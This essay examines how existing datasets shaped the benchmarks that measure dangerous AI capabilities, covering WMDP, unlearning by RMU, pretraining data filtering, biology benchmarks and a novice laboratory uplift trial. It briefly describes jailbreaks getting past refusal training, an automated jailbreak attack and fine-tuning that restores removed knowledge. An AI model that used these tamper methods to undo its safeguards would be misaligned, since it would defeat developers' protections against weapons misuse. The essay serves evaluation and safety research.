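# How available datasets have shaped the concepts used to measure dangerous AI capabilities

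## How a dataset can come to define what it measures

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. AI companies and government institutes run these tests on new models, and companies use the results when deciding whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Test designers have to turn a broad worry into specific tasks that can be scored. They have often taken these tasks from material that already existed or that they could produce cheaply, and in some cases the material seems to have influenced what people mean by a dangerous capability.

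*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave an early and full statement of the idea of dangerous capabilities. It separated what a model can do from whether the model tends to use its abilities harmfully, which it called alignment. It listed nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation (escaping its developer's control and paying for its own computing). It defined extreme harm as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It proposed using test results in a risk assessment that would inform decisions about training, release and security. A bad enough result would justify delaying or pausing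 a training run.

A high score on a hard task is not enough to show that a model is dangerous, Carter Musheno argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Musheno counts a skill as a dangerous capability when it weakens a constraint that stands between a particular actor and a particular harm. For example, someone who learns about uranium enrichment from a model still needs centrifuges. The relevant measure is therefore uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it.

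Many leading developers have published frontier safety policies, which set capability thresholds and describe what the developer will do when a model reaches them. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer requires extra safeguards or scrutiny. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies' policies as of that December. Nine had explicit capability thresholds, and nine had conditions for halting a release. Anthropic's policy, for example, had a threshold for models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI committed not to release a model that reached its "High" threshold until the company had sufficiently reduced the risks, and to apply safeguards even during development if a model reached its "Critical"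 threshold. Governments have also adopted thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess them, and signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and make them "measurable".

Anthropic's threshold describes people with modest training getting hold of a weapon. No company can safely test this directly, so staff give the model questions and exercises and infer from the results whether it meets the threshold. Companies differ in how much of that inference they leave to judgement. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible. METR found that xAI and Magic rely much more than most companies on quantitative benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. If a company writes a benchmark score into its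 threshold, the people who wrote the benchmark have partly decided what the company will treat as dangerous.

### From a worry to a score

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) introduced computer scientists to the vocabulary social scientists use for this problem. In one of its examples, many American school districts want to measure how effective their teachers are. Teacher effectiveness is the construct, the property they want to measure, and nobody can observe it directly. SAS, a software company, supplies a system that estimates it from changes in students' scores on standardised tests. The choice of tasks and scores to represent the construct is the operationalisation. The test scores are a proxy, a measurable substitute for the construct.

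The main SAS model makes strong assumptions. It starts by treating every teacher as average for the district or state, then adjusts the estimate up or down based on students' scores. It also attributes each student's score entirely to present and past teachers, apart from random error, so a flood that closed a school for a month could count against its teachers. SAS has two versions of the model, one for places that test students in consecutive grades and one for other testing arrangements, so how a teacher is rated depends partly on which exams the district already gives.

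Construct validity is how far a test measures what its designers say it measures. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of safety studies, lists checks that also apply, with little change, to measuring teaching in schools. Have the designers defined the construct precisely? Do the scores agree with other measures of it, such as the opinion of experienced classroom observers? Do they distinguish good teaching from similar things, such as coaching for the exam? Could something else explain the result, such as students having seen the questions before?

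Even a valid benchmark can saturate, meaning that scores become so high that it no longer separates systems. Similarly, if nearly every class in a district comes close to full marks on an exam, the remaining differences are mostly noise and the exam no longer separates good teachers from very good ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) introduces an index of saturation. The gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores is divided by the expected error in that gap to give R, and the index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the leading models become indistinguishable. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth 94% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions, the index is about 0.91, which falls in the paper's top band. (The formula counts such a benchmark as only 100 questions, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate.) The index can also be high when the leading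 models cluster at low scores, which the paper calls stagnation rather than saturation. Nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks examined showed saturation. The paper adds that if a benchmark was valid, saturation may simply mean that models have mastered the task.

Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if these were the same thing as a model's capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that many benchmarks do not accurately measure the capability they are supposed to assess.

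### Earlier work on categories and benchmarks

The idea that record-keeping can shape a concept is older than AI testing. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied classification systems such as the International Classification of Diseases. The first version of that classification had about 200 diseases because no more would fit on the large census sheets of the time. "Each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another," they write, and they regard this as unavoidable and not bad in itself. They worry that people stop noticing the categories once they are in daily use.

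Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, raised a similar concern about machine learning, arguing that a few influential benchmarks had become stand-ins for general ability without the construct validity for that role. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dominated image recognition research for years, illustrates how this happens. Its makers took its categories from WordNet, an existing database of English words, so WordNet helped determine what counted as object recognition for a computer.

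In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) used a public catalogue of machine-learning papers from 2015 to 2020 to measure how often researchers worked with datasets made for a different task. In the median research community, 57.8% of the papers they counted did so. The median was 71.9% in computer vision. In image generation, only 7.49% of papers used datasets made for image generation. Across the whole catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

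Borrowing was much rarer in research on language, where the median was 27.4%, and tests of language models come mostly from that field. The figures also stop in 2020, before most work on dangerous capabilities began. They make it plausible that designers of tests for dangerous capabilities would use existing material, but they are not evidence that any particular designer did.

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that AI benchmarks "help determine what these systems are taken to be", and that the rewards of high scores go increasingly to powerful, industry-funded laboratories. They call many benchmarks "largely useless", citing a review of 445 of them that found weak definitions and little reported validation. That verdict seems too strong, since a benchmark may be valid even if its makers never reported a validity check, but the argument about influence does not depend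 on benchmarks being useless.

### Three ways a dataset shapes a concept

Branford and Kraft use Wallach and colleagues' account of how measurement should work. Researchers start with a loose background concept, choose one precise version of it for a stated purpose, build an instrument for that version, and only then take measurements. A designer who starts from a convenient dataset does some of these steps in reverse, and the effect on the concept depends on which step the data determines.

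The available data sometimes determines how a concept is defined. Jacobs and Wallach report that COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This definition excludes undetected crimes, which leave no record. Similarly, RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used benchmark, relies on an existing automatic scoring service to decide which sentences are toxic. According to Branford and Kraft, that service has become the accepted standard. Among dangerous capabilities, the most likely example is hazardous knowledge, which researchers have measured with multiple-choice questions.

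A dataset can also affect which part of a risk gets studied without changing how the risk is defined. Researchers have studied help with biological weapons largely through written biology tests, cyberattack through hacking contests, autonomy and AI research through programming tasks that come with ready-made tests, and persuasion through arguments on Reddit. Even if nobody thinks these cover the whole danger, the results come from the part they do cover, and it is easy to start treating that part as the whole.

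The remaining possibility is that a dataset shapes the unit in which people express a danger. Units carry assumptions, as Britain's Universal Credit benefit showed. The system measured a claimant's monthly income over a rolling one-month window, so someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefit as a result. Two units matter most for dangerous AI. One is human working time, the hours a person would need for a task that a model can complete. The other is training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. Some laws use training compute as a stand-in for danger, but *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) points out that it describes inputs, not capability.

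### Convenience, and reasons that resemble it

The most obvious reason to use existing data is that it costs less. Large datasets are expensive, and Koch and colleagues note that some require privileged material such as medical records. Automatic scoring, in which a program rather than a person grades each answer, saves money every time someone runs the test. Shevlane and colleagues recommended it for many evaluations but warned that evaluating some capabilities requires human raters or participants.

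Freedom to publish matters more in testing for dangerous capabilities than in most of machine learning. A good set of questions about weapons is itself hazardous, because other people could train a model on it, so a designer who wants to share a test has a motive to pick milder questions. A familiar format also helps with readers and reviewers. Koch and colleagues describe how researchers gain legitimacy by using benchmarks that others recognise. Akhtar and colleagues observe that human baselines are often unavailable or inconsistently measured. Designers can avoid the considerable work of a separate study by using tasks that people have already attempted.

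Each of these practices can also have a good justification. A program grades the same answer the same way each time, which lets different laboratories compare results. Koch and colleagues consider some concentration on a shared benchmark healthy because it lets a field find out whether the benchmark is any good. Human results give a model's score a point of comparison. A milder test may be the only responsible one, since testing the dangerous capability itself can mean prompting a model to take part in weapons work. Keeping questions private may protect the test as well as the public, because questions that leak into training data no longer measure what a model can do.

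A designer who chooses a task for good reasons, rather than for convenience, starts from a specific harm and can trace the path from the model's ability to that harm and explain why this task tracks it better than others would. OpenAI's policy requires part of this reasoning. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company's conditions for tracking a capability include an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm. When a task is both convenient and well reasoned, it is useful to ask whether the designer would have chosen it if it had cost ten times as much.

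### What would count as evidence

It is hard to tell from a finished benchmark why its makers designed it as they did. *Bringing the People Back In* (2020), a research agenda for the history of machine-learning data, proposes studying how dataset makers explain their decisions and the chance conditions under which they worked. Four kinds of evidence bear on whether data shaped a concept used to measure dangerous capabilities.

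The first evidence to check is the dates, because a dataset cannot have shaped a definition that people were already using. But an early date proves little alone, since designers may pick old material for excellent reasons. Their own statements are more direct evidence. Published papers tend to present choices as principled, so an admission that designers chose a source because it was free, or because a program could grade it, deserves more weight than a general claim that the source is realistic.

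Convenience explains much of the choice of dataset if the designers knew of a test closer to the harm and rejected it as too slow or expensive. It explains much less if no such test existed, in which case the fair comparison is with having no measurement at all.

The strongest evidence that a dataset has shaped a concept is that the concept changed when the data did. This can happen when models saturate a test and designers have to replace it. If the working definition of the danger then changes to fit the new tasks while the feared harm stays the same, the new data probably caused the change. Designers may instead have learned something from the old test. Once models answer every knowledge question, a sensible designer may conclude that knowledge is no longer the obstacle and turn to practical skill. Telling the two explanations apart requires checking dated statements to see whether anyone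 argued for the new definition before the new data was available. A written account of the threat that predates the dataset is evidence against convenience having shaped the definition, and so is a designer's decision to pay for purpose-built tasks when cheaper ones were available.

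## Multiple-choice questions and the idea of hazardous knowledge

In March 2024, researchers from about twenty institutions, including the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) describes it as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that would help someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A model picks one of four answers to each question, and the percentage it gets right serves as a measure of its hazardous knowledge.

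AI companies were already testing for these dangers, but privately, largely by hand, and for only a few specific routes to harm. Outside researchers could not use those tests to check whether their ideas for making models safer worked, so Li and colleagues wanted a test that anyone could run.

### Questions close to the danger

The team started with threat models, which are accounts of how an attack would proceed and where an AI system might help. In the biological model, an attacker forms a plan, goes through rounds of designing, building and testing an agent, and then releases it. In the cyberattack model, the attacker gathers information about the target, finds a weakness and writes code to exploit it, breaks in, and keeps control of the machine. The chemical model runs from buying ingredients to using the weapon. Academics and technical consultants wrote questions that an attacker might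 face along the way, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop, or about $48 for each of the 4,157 questions in the first version.

Because the questions would be public, the team avoided the most dangerous knowledge and wrote each question about what they called a precursor, a neighbour or a component of it. A component question might cover one part of a malicious program, for example, but not how the parts fit together. The team removed questions that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then reviewed every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers helped check the whole set against American export controls.

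The original abstract of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) gives the benchmark's size as 4,157 questions, while the later version in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning gives 3,668. The smaller figure matches the paper's breakdown of 1,987 questions on cybersecurity (54%), 1,273 on biology (35%) and 408 on chemistry (11%). The paper gives no reason for the reduction of 489 questions.

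The threat models clearly influenced the choice of questions. About 62% of the cybersecurity questions concern finding weaknesses and writing code to exploit them, which Li and colleagues consider the hardest part of many attacks and one where language models could help a lot. In biology, the need to publish safely limited this influence. The team covered the release of an agent mostly through the history of weapons programmes and attacks, and left out further material on releasing pandemic pathogens because it was too sensitive. The public test therefore has limited coverage of release, a stage that any real attack would have to include.

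### Why multiple choice

Li and colleagues give two reasons for using multiple-choice questions. They wanted an automatic measure that other researchers could easily build on, and multiple choice was already a common way to test what language models know, as in MMLU, a well-known general-knowledge benchmark with 57 subjects. Both reasons are about convenience, although automatic scoring also makes results easier to compare. Neither is specific to weapons, and both would equally support a multiple-choice test of another subject, such as tax law.

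Convenience is a weaker explanation for the choice of topics, since the team reasoned from threats and paid experts to write new questions. But many of the biology questions came from open-access papers, which were probably in the models' training data. The paper acknowledges that a model could do well by remembering those papers without understanding them, and that the questions cannot show whether a model would give useful help to someone planning an attack.

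Some biologists would object that a lack of knowledge is not what stops people from making biological weapons, because they also need materials and equipment. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may make those easier to get, and that some knowledge helps people get around the obstacles, for instance by exploiting gaps in the screening of DNA orders. They also argue that knowing about a more dangerous agent raises the expected harm even if the other obstacles remain. These are reasonable grounds for measuring knowledge, but they do not show that a lack of knowledge is the main obstacle. Answering that question takes tests of laboratory skill and trials with novices.

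According to the paper, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps needed to make a weapon. WMDP is therefore better at clearing weak models than at identifying dangerous ones. This limited its use for leading models even in 2024, because OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 82% on the biology questions, 65% on chemistry and 55% on cybersecurity, where random guessing would score 25%. The paper suggests that models above a chosen score could be tested more thoroughly, for example by having biosecurity experts try to get dangerous help from them.

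There is some evidence that scores on the milder questions track scores on more sensitive ones. The team withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and used them as a private test. A small open model, Zephyr-7B, scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after the researchers tried to remove its hazardous knowledge. This shows that safe questions can stand in for sensitive ones, but it is not enough to establish the paper's claim that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use. The result comes from one model, the same group of writers produced both sets of questions, and both sets are multiple-choice, so neither requires a model to help anyone do anything.

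### Deleting dangerous facts

WMDP was also meant for testing unlearning, which means altering a trained model to remove particular knowledge. Developers mostly rely on training models to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get round this with specially written prompts called jailbreaks. Li and colleagues argue that a jailbreak would be of little use if the model did not have the knowledge.

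Because of this second purpose, they chose questions partly by whether anyone would want to remove the answers from a model. They favoured offensive knowledge because removing defensive knowledge, such as laboratory safety procedures, could hurt legitimate users. They also expected that removing knowledge of the precursors of a dangerous subject would remove much of the knowledge of the subject itself.

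Their own method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. It trains the model to reduce the sum of two penalties:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The first penalty is the squared distance between the model's activations on hazardous text and a fixed random direction, scaled up to an unusually large size. Reducing it makes those activations so abnormal that later parts of the model cannot use them properly. The second penalty measures how far the activations on ordinary Wikipedia text have moved from those of the original model, and the number α sets its weight. For biology, the hazardous text consisted of research papers, including those behind the WMDP questions. For cybersecurity, it came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, after a keyword search and filtering by another language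 model.

RMU lowered the scores of Yi-34B, a larger open model, from 75.3% to 30.7% on biology and from 49.7% to 29.0% on cybersecurity, while the model's score on MMLU as a whole fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. Scores fell much further on MMLU's questions in neighbouring subjects, from 57.2% to 22.3% in virology, slightly worse than guessing, and from 84% to 46% in computer security. These are introductory subjects that Li and colleagues wanted to preserve.

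"The WMDP Benchmark" reports similar damage in an experiment unrelated to weapons. When the researchers used RMU to make Zephyr-7B forget international and professional law, its score on jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. They did not try to remove chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the harm to the model's general abilities.

It is also doubtful that RMU removed the knowledge, because fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller body of text, restored the cybersecurity score. The paper concedes that RMU may hide knowledge more than it removes it. Two other results suggest removal. A simple classifier trained on the altered model's activations could recover the answers only slightly better than chance, and an automated jailbreak that worked on the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps failed on the altered version after 2,500. However, the jailbreak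 test used just one prompt from each field.

The researchers count unlearning as successful when a model's score on WMDP falls and its scores on general tests stay the same. This encourages people to think of danger as a set of facts, separate from the rest of a model's knowledge, that engineers can find and delete. Under the CSIS guide's definition, by contrast, a skill is dangerous when it weakens a constraint on a particular actor, so the same fact might matter a great deal to a novice and not at all to a virologist. Li and colleagues call unlearning one part of a larger solution and warn that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety. But an unlearning method still does better on the benchmark if it deletes more of the tested facts, whether or not this makes an attack harder.

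### Leaving the facts out of training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to stop models from learning the facts at all. They focused mainly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, so any safeguard has to survive deliberate attempts to undo it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text related to WMDP's biology questions.

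Their filter began with a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from the research papers that came with WMDP. Any document containing at least two of these terms was a candidate for removal. In the stronger version of the filter, the researchers discarded every candidate, which removed 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. In the weaker version, they ran the final phase's candidates through a classifier and kept those it labeled harmless, which reduced the share discarded in that phase to about 5%.

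The term list was broad. In one evaluation, it caught 98% of the documents the researchers wanted to remove, but 56% of the documents it flagged were about something else. A random sample of the terms includes "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", which appear in plenty of harmless medical writing.

The filtered models knew much less of the targeted biology than the unfiltered one and did about as well on unrelated subjects. To test whether the filtered models could be tampered with, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of WMDP's biology papers, over 10,000 steps. The models still resisted learning the material, whereas safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The researchers note that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms, and that a determined attacker could continue for longer at little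 extra cost. They think good training data might be harder to get, and cite WMDP's cost of over $200,000.

This is better evidence for the stock-of-facts picture than the unlearning experiments. It suggests that some specialised knowledge comes from a fairly small share of a model's training data, and that a developer can keep that knowledge out of the model by filtering the data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific facts but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text, which do not depend on precise knowledge. When other researchers had filtered toxic material from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate.

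A model can still use facts it never learned if they are supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the summary.

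A low WMDP score is less reassuring if the model can search the web, as many now can, because it may then pass questions it fails from memory. The researchers respond that such a model probably adds little, since the user could have done the search. That seems right for looking up a single fact. It is less convincing for a novice who has found ten technical papers and needs help understanding them, and WMDP does not test for that kind of help.

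WMDP also shaped almost every stage of this study. Its papers supplied the list of terms, the main examples for training the classifier, the text for the fine-tuning attacks and the summaries for the new questions, and its own questions measured the results. The researchers even trained their models until they reached 50% on WMDP's biology section. They say that real deployment requires a careful line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, but add that "we do not confront this challenge here" and take the existing benchmark as their target. This is direct evidence of a dataset supplying a working definition. The choice was sensible for an experiment about filtering, since a new definition would have been a separate and expensive project, but it means that "dangerous biology" in this study is, in practice, whatever resembles the papers that the WMDP team collected in 2024.

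### Answers without the questions

O'Brien and colleagues also found that many of WMDP's biology questions can be answered without reading the question. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46%. Their unfiltered model, after training on 550 billion tokens, scored 53%.

To find the questions with this problem, the researchers showed three larger language models only the four answer options. The models chose correctly 55%, 51% and 50% of the time. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions (32%). If they had guessed randomly and independently, all three would have been right on about 20 questions, or one in 64. The researchers removed the 405 questions and called the remaining 868 the robust subset.

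Removing the guessable questions reduces the apparent effect of filtering by about a third. On all 1,273 questions, the unfiltered model scored 52.8% and the strongly filtered one 39.9%, a gap of 12.9 percentage points. On the 868 robust questions, the scores were 43.2% and 34.7%, a gap of 8.5 points.

Some answers in the robust subset can also be guessed. The best of the three guessers was right on about 696 of the original questions, so removing the 405 leaves it with 291 correct out of 868, or 34%. The filtered models scored almost exactly the same when shown the questions. The guesser was a much larger model, so the match may be a coincidence, but it would be risky to treat the filtered models' remaining nine points above chance as knowledge of biology.

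Some of these guesses may rely on knowledge of biology rather than shortcuts. In some of the published examples, the options are complete statements about biology, so a model could pick the right one by knowing that it is true. The filtered model scored 49% on the 405 guessable questions, against 73% for the unfiltered model. This gap suggests that knowledge matters, because a habit of choosing long answers should not depend so much on having read virology papers. The guessable questions probably measure a mixture of biological knowledge and test-taking skill.

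The same problem casts doubt on the unlearning results. After RMU, Yi-34B scored 30.7% on the biology questions, far below the 46% that comes from always picking the longest answer. If the model had only lost some facts, it could still have used such clues. The low score suggests that RMU damaged the model's ability to handle questions on the subject at all, which fits how the method works.

In another experiment in the same study, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false information, then trained their models on the result, hoping to make them more ignorant. Scores on the hazardous biology questions often went up instead. The researchers suspect that the false papers familiarised the models with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them guess. They also tested the models on 1,076 questions without showing the options together, measuring the probability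 they assigned to each answer separately. The filtered models performed no better than chance on this test, so the evidence that filtering causes real ignorance is not limited to the multiple-choice scores.

### WMDP in a 2026 safety assessment

Developers still use WMDP. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers the risks of releasing Code World Model, an open-weight model for writing and reasoning about code. The model scored 63.6% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, compared with 70.5% for Meta's earlier Llama 4 Maverick, 69.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and 61.4% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Meta used these results as one piece of evidence that the release would not add to the risks from models people could already download.

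Meta also gave the models hacking exercises, and their ranking changed. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest score on the knowledge questions but solved the fewest of 40 problems from hacking competitions, with seven. The model with the lowest knowledge score, gpt-oss-120b, solved the most, with eleven. This is weak evidence, since it comes from four models and a difference of four problems, but it fits the idea that knowing about attacks and carrying them out are different abilities.

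For biology and chemistry, Meta included WMDP among its public tests and added two groups of private ones. The more sensitive group covered work that leads directly to harmful agents, or deliberate stand-ins for that work. Meta listed construct validity as a limitation of both its cybersecurity tests and its biology and chemistry tests. It called its hacking exercises "useful proxies" but said they did not cover the full range of cybersecurity skills, and it said the biology and chemistry tests left out other abilities that could help someone cause harm.

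WMDP works best for this kind of comparison. Meta needed to know whether its model was more dangerous than models already in circulation, which requires a test it can give to all of them under the same conditions. Because the questions are public, outsiders can repeat the comparison, which they could not do with a company's private questions. O'Brien and colleagues could also use the public questions to discover how many were guessable and publish a corrected set. The WMDP team could release the benchmark only because it had left out the most dangerous material, so the realistic alternative for outside researchers in 2024 was often to have no shared test.

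## Biology tests and what happened in the laboratory

Li and colleagues wrote WMDP to measure danger, but AI companies have also drawn conclusions about biological weapons from tests designed to find out whether AI could usefully assist biologists. The best known of these is the Language Agent Biology Benchmark (LAB-Bench), which the research organisation FutureHouse released in 2024. Its multiple-choice questions cover ordinary research work, such as interpreting figures, handling genetic sequences and checking laboratory procedures.

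By mid-2025, sections of LAB-Bench were among the three public benchmarks that developers used most often to assess biological risk, as Ho and Berg (2025) found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI. For one section, FutureHouse inserted errors into published procedures and asked models to spot them. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble the ones people really make. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct procedure, so it is unclear what a good score means for safety. As with WMDP, a poor score is more informative than a good one, because the skills that LAB-Bench tests would also help a cancer researcher.

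LAB-Bench was convenient to reuse because someone else had already paid for it and developers could run it at little cost. It cost about $2.9 million to make, according to figures in an essay that METR published. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, spent an estimated $0.4 million on a test aimed much more closely at dangerous work with viruses. That test came out only in April 2025, so it was not an option for developers who used LAB-Bench before then.

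The material available to LAB-Bench's makers also limited what they could ask. In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, OpenAI criticized existing benchmarks for relying on charts and images selected for scientific papers. Everyday results are messier, so OpenAI's new benchmark uses raw experimental data in 100 routine tasks. Its stated purpose, like LAB-Bench's, is to help scientists, so a developer that used it as evidence about weapons would be repurposing it, as happened with LAB-Bench.

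### Questions about unwritten know-how

SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure tacit knowledge, the know-how that experienced people have but rarely write down. The questions are about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong, and they often include an image. SecureBio meant the answers to be impossible to look up online. Expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

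That figure sounds worse than it is because the scoring is strict. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. An expert who judged each of five statements correctly 74% of the time would get all five right only about 22% of the time (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22). Random guessing would succeed about once in 32 attempts. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the experts.

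Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative about biological risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP. But a written question can only test know-how that somebody can write down. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes expert judgement, which people could put into words but often don't, from bodily skill, such as handling liquids precisely. It also describes knowledge that is spread across the members of a team. The test mostly measures expert judgement.

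Researchers were describing tacit knowledge as a major obstacle to biological weapons by 2014, before the test existed, in work that Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) cite in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. SecureBio therefore started from an existing idea of the danger and paid for new questions to fit it, which counts against the explanation that it measured whatever was convenient. The written format still determined which part of the idea the test could measure.

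### What eight developers had tested by mid-2025

Ho and Berg examined what eight AI companies had published about testing for biological risk. As far as they could find, four of the companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not said whether they ran any tests. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are based on small numbers of evaluations. Anthropic reported ten for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported only four for o3 and o4-mini.

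Models had quickly approached the maximum score on most of the public question sets. Of the three most common sets, only the Virology Capabilities Test still left models much room to improve, and they already scored higher than the experts on it.

Companies published so little about their other evaluations that outsiders could not tell what the results meant. For instance, Anthropic ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and treated a fivefold improvement over using the internet alone as a sign of significant additional risk. The internet-only group scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would be 125%, but Anthropic did not say whether scores could exceed 100%.

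The evaluations largely left out hands-on skill at the bench and access to a well-equipped laboratory, two physical obstacles that sceptics consider important. Such a laboratory is expensive and hard to set up without attracting attention. Ho and Berg consider both objections valid, though they suspect that sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of hands-on skill, since virologists do not usually single it out as the main obstacle. They also note that people who worry more about the risk could reply that many people already have access to such a laboratory.

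Overall, they did not find strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they thought Anthropic was largely right to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had said that it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, which is a weaker claim than saying it had found the danger. By then the tests were useful mainly for showing that a model lacked dangerous capabilities, and the leading models scored too well for the tests to show this.

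### The Active Site trial

Most earlier studies of uplift had asked people to write plans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over the internet, and the improvement was not statistically significant. The research institute RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan attacks with or without AI and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (P = 0.64). *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) notes that RAND's result applies to models from the summer of 2023.

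In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site tested novices in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Half came from biological fields, so many already knew some biology.

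The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI. Over the next eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask for outside help.

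The three core tasks, out of five, were keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they represent much of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three-quarters of the time if AI made no difference. The success rates in the table come from Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

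| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine people succeeded, so one or two more successes in either group would have made the main result look different. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is decent evidence against a very large benefit from AI, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

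AI had its clearest effect on keeping cells alive. The difference in the full sample fell just short of significance (P = 0.059), but the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet-only group succeeded (P = 0.025). This result is suggestive, but the researchers compared several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons. Analyzing only regular attendees also loses some of the benefit of random assignment, because AI may have influenced who stayed.

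After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17.) Using a separate model for each of these four tasks, they estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

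The count of steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a few capable people can put their group ahead on several consecutive steps. Still, the trial lasted only eight weeks, and Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further might eventually finish. A test that records only complete success would not measure this partial progress.

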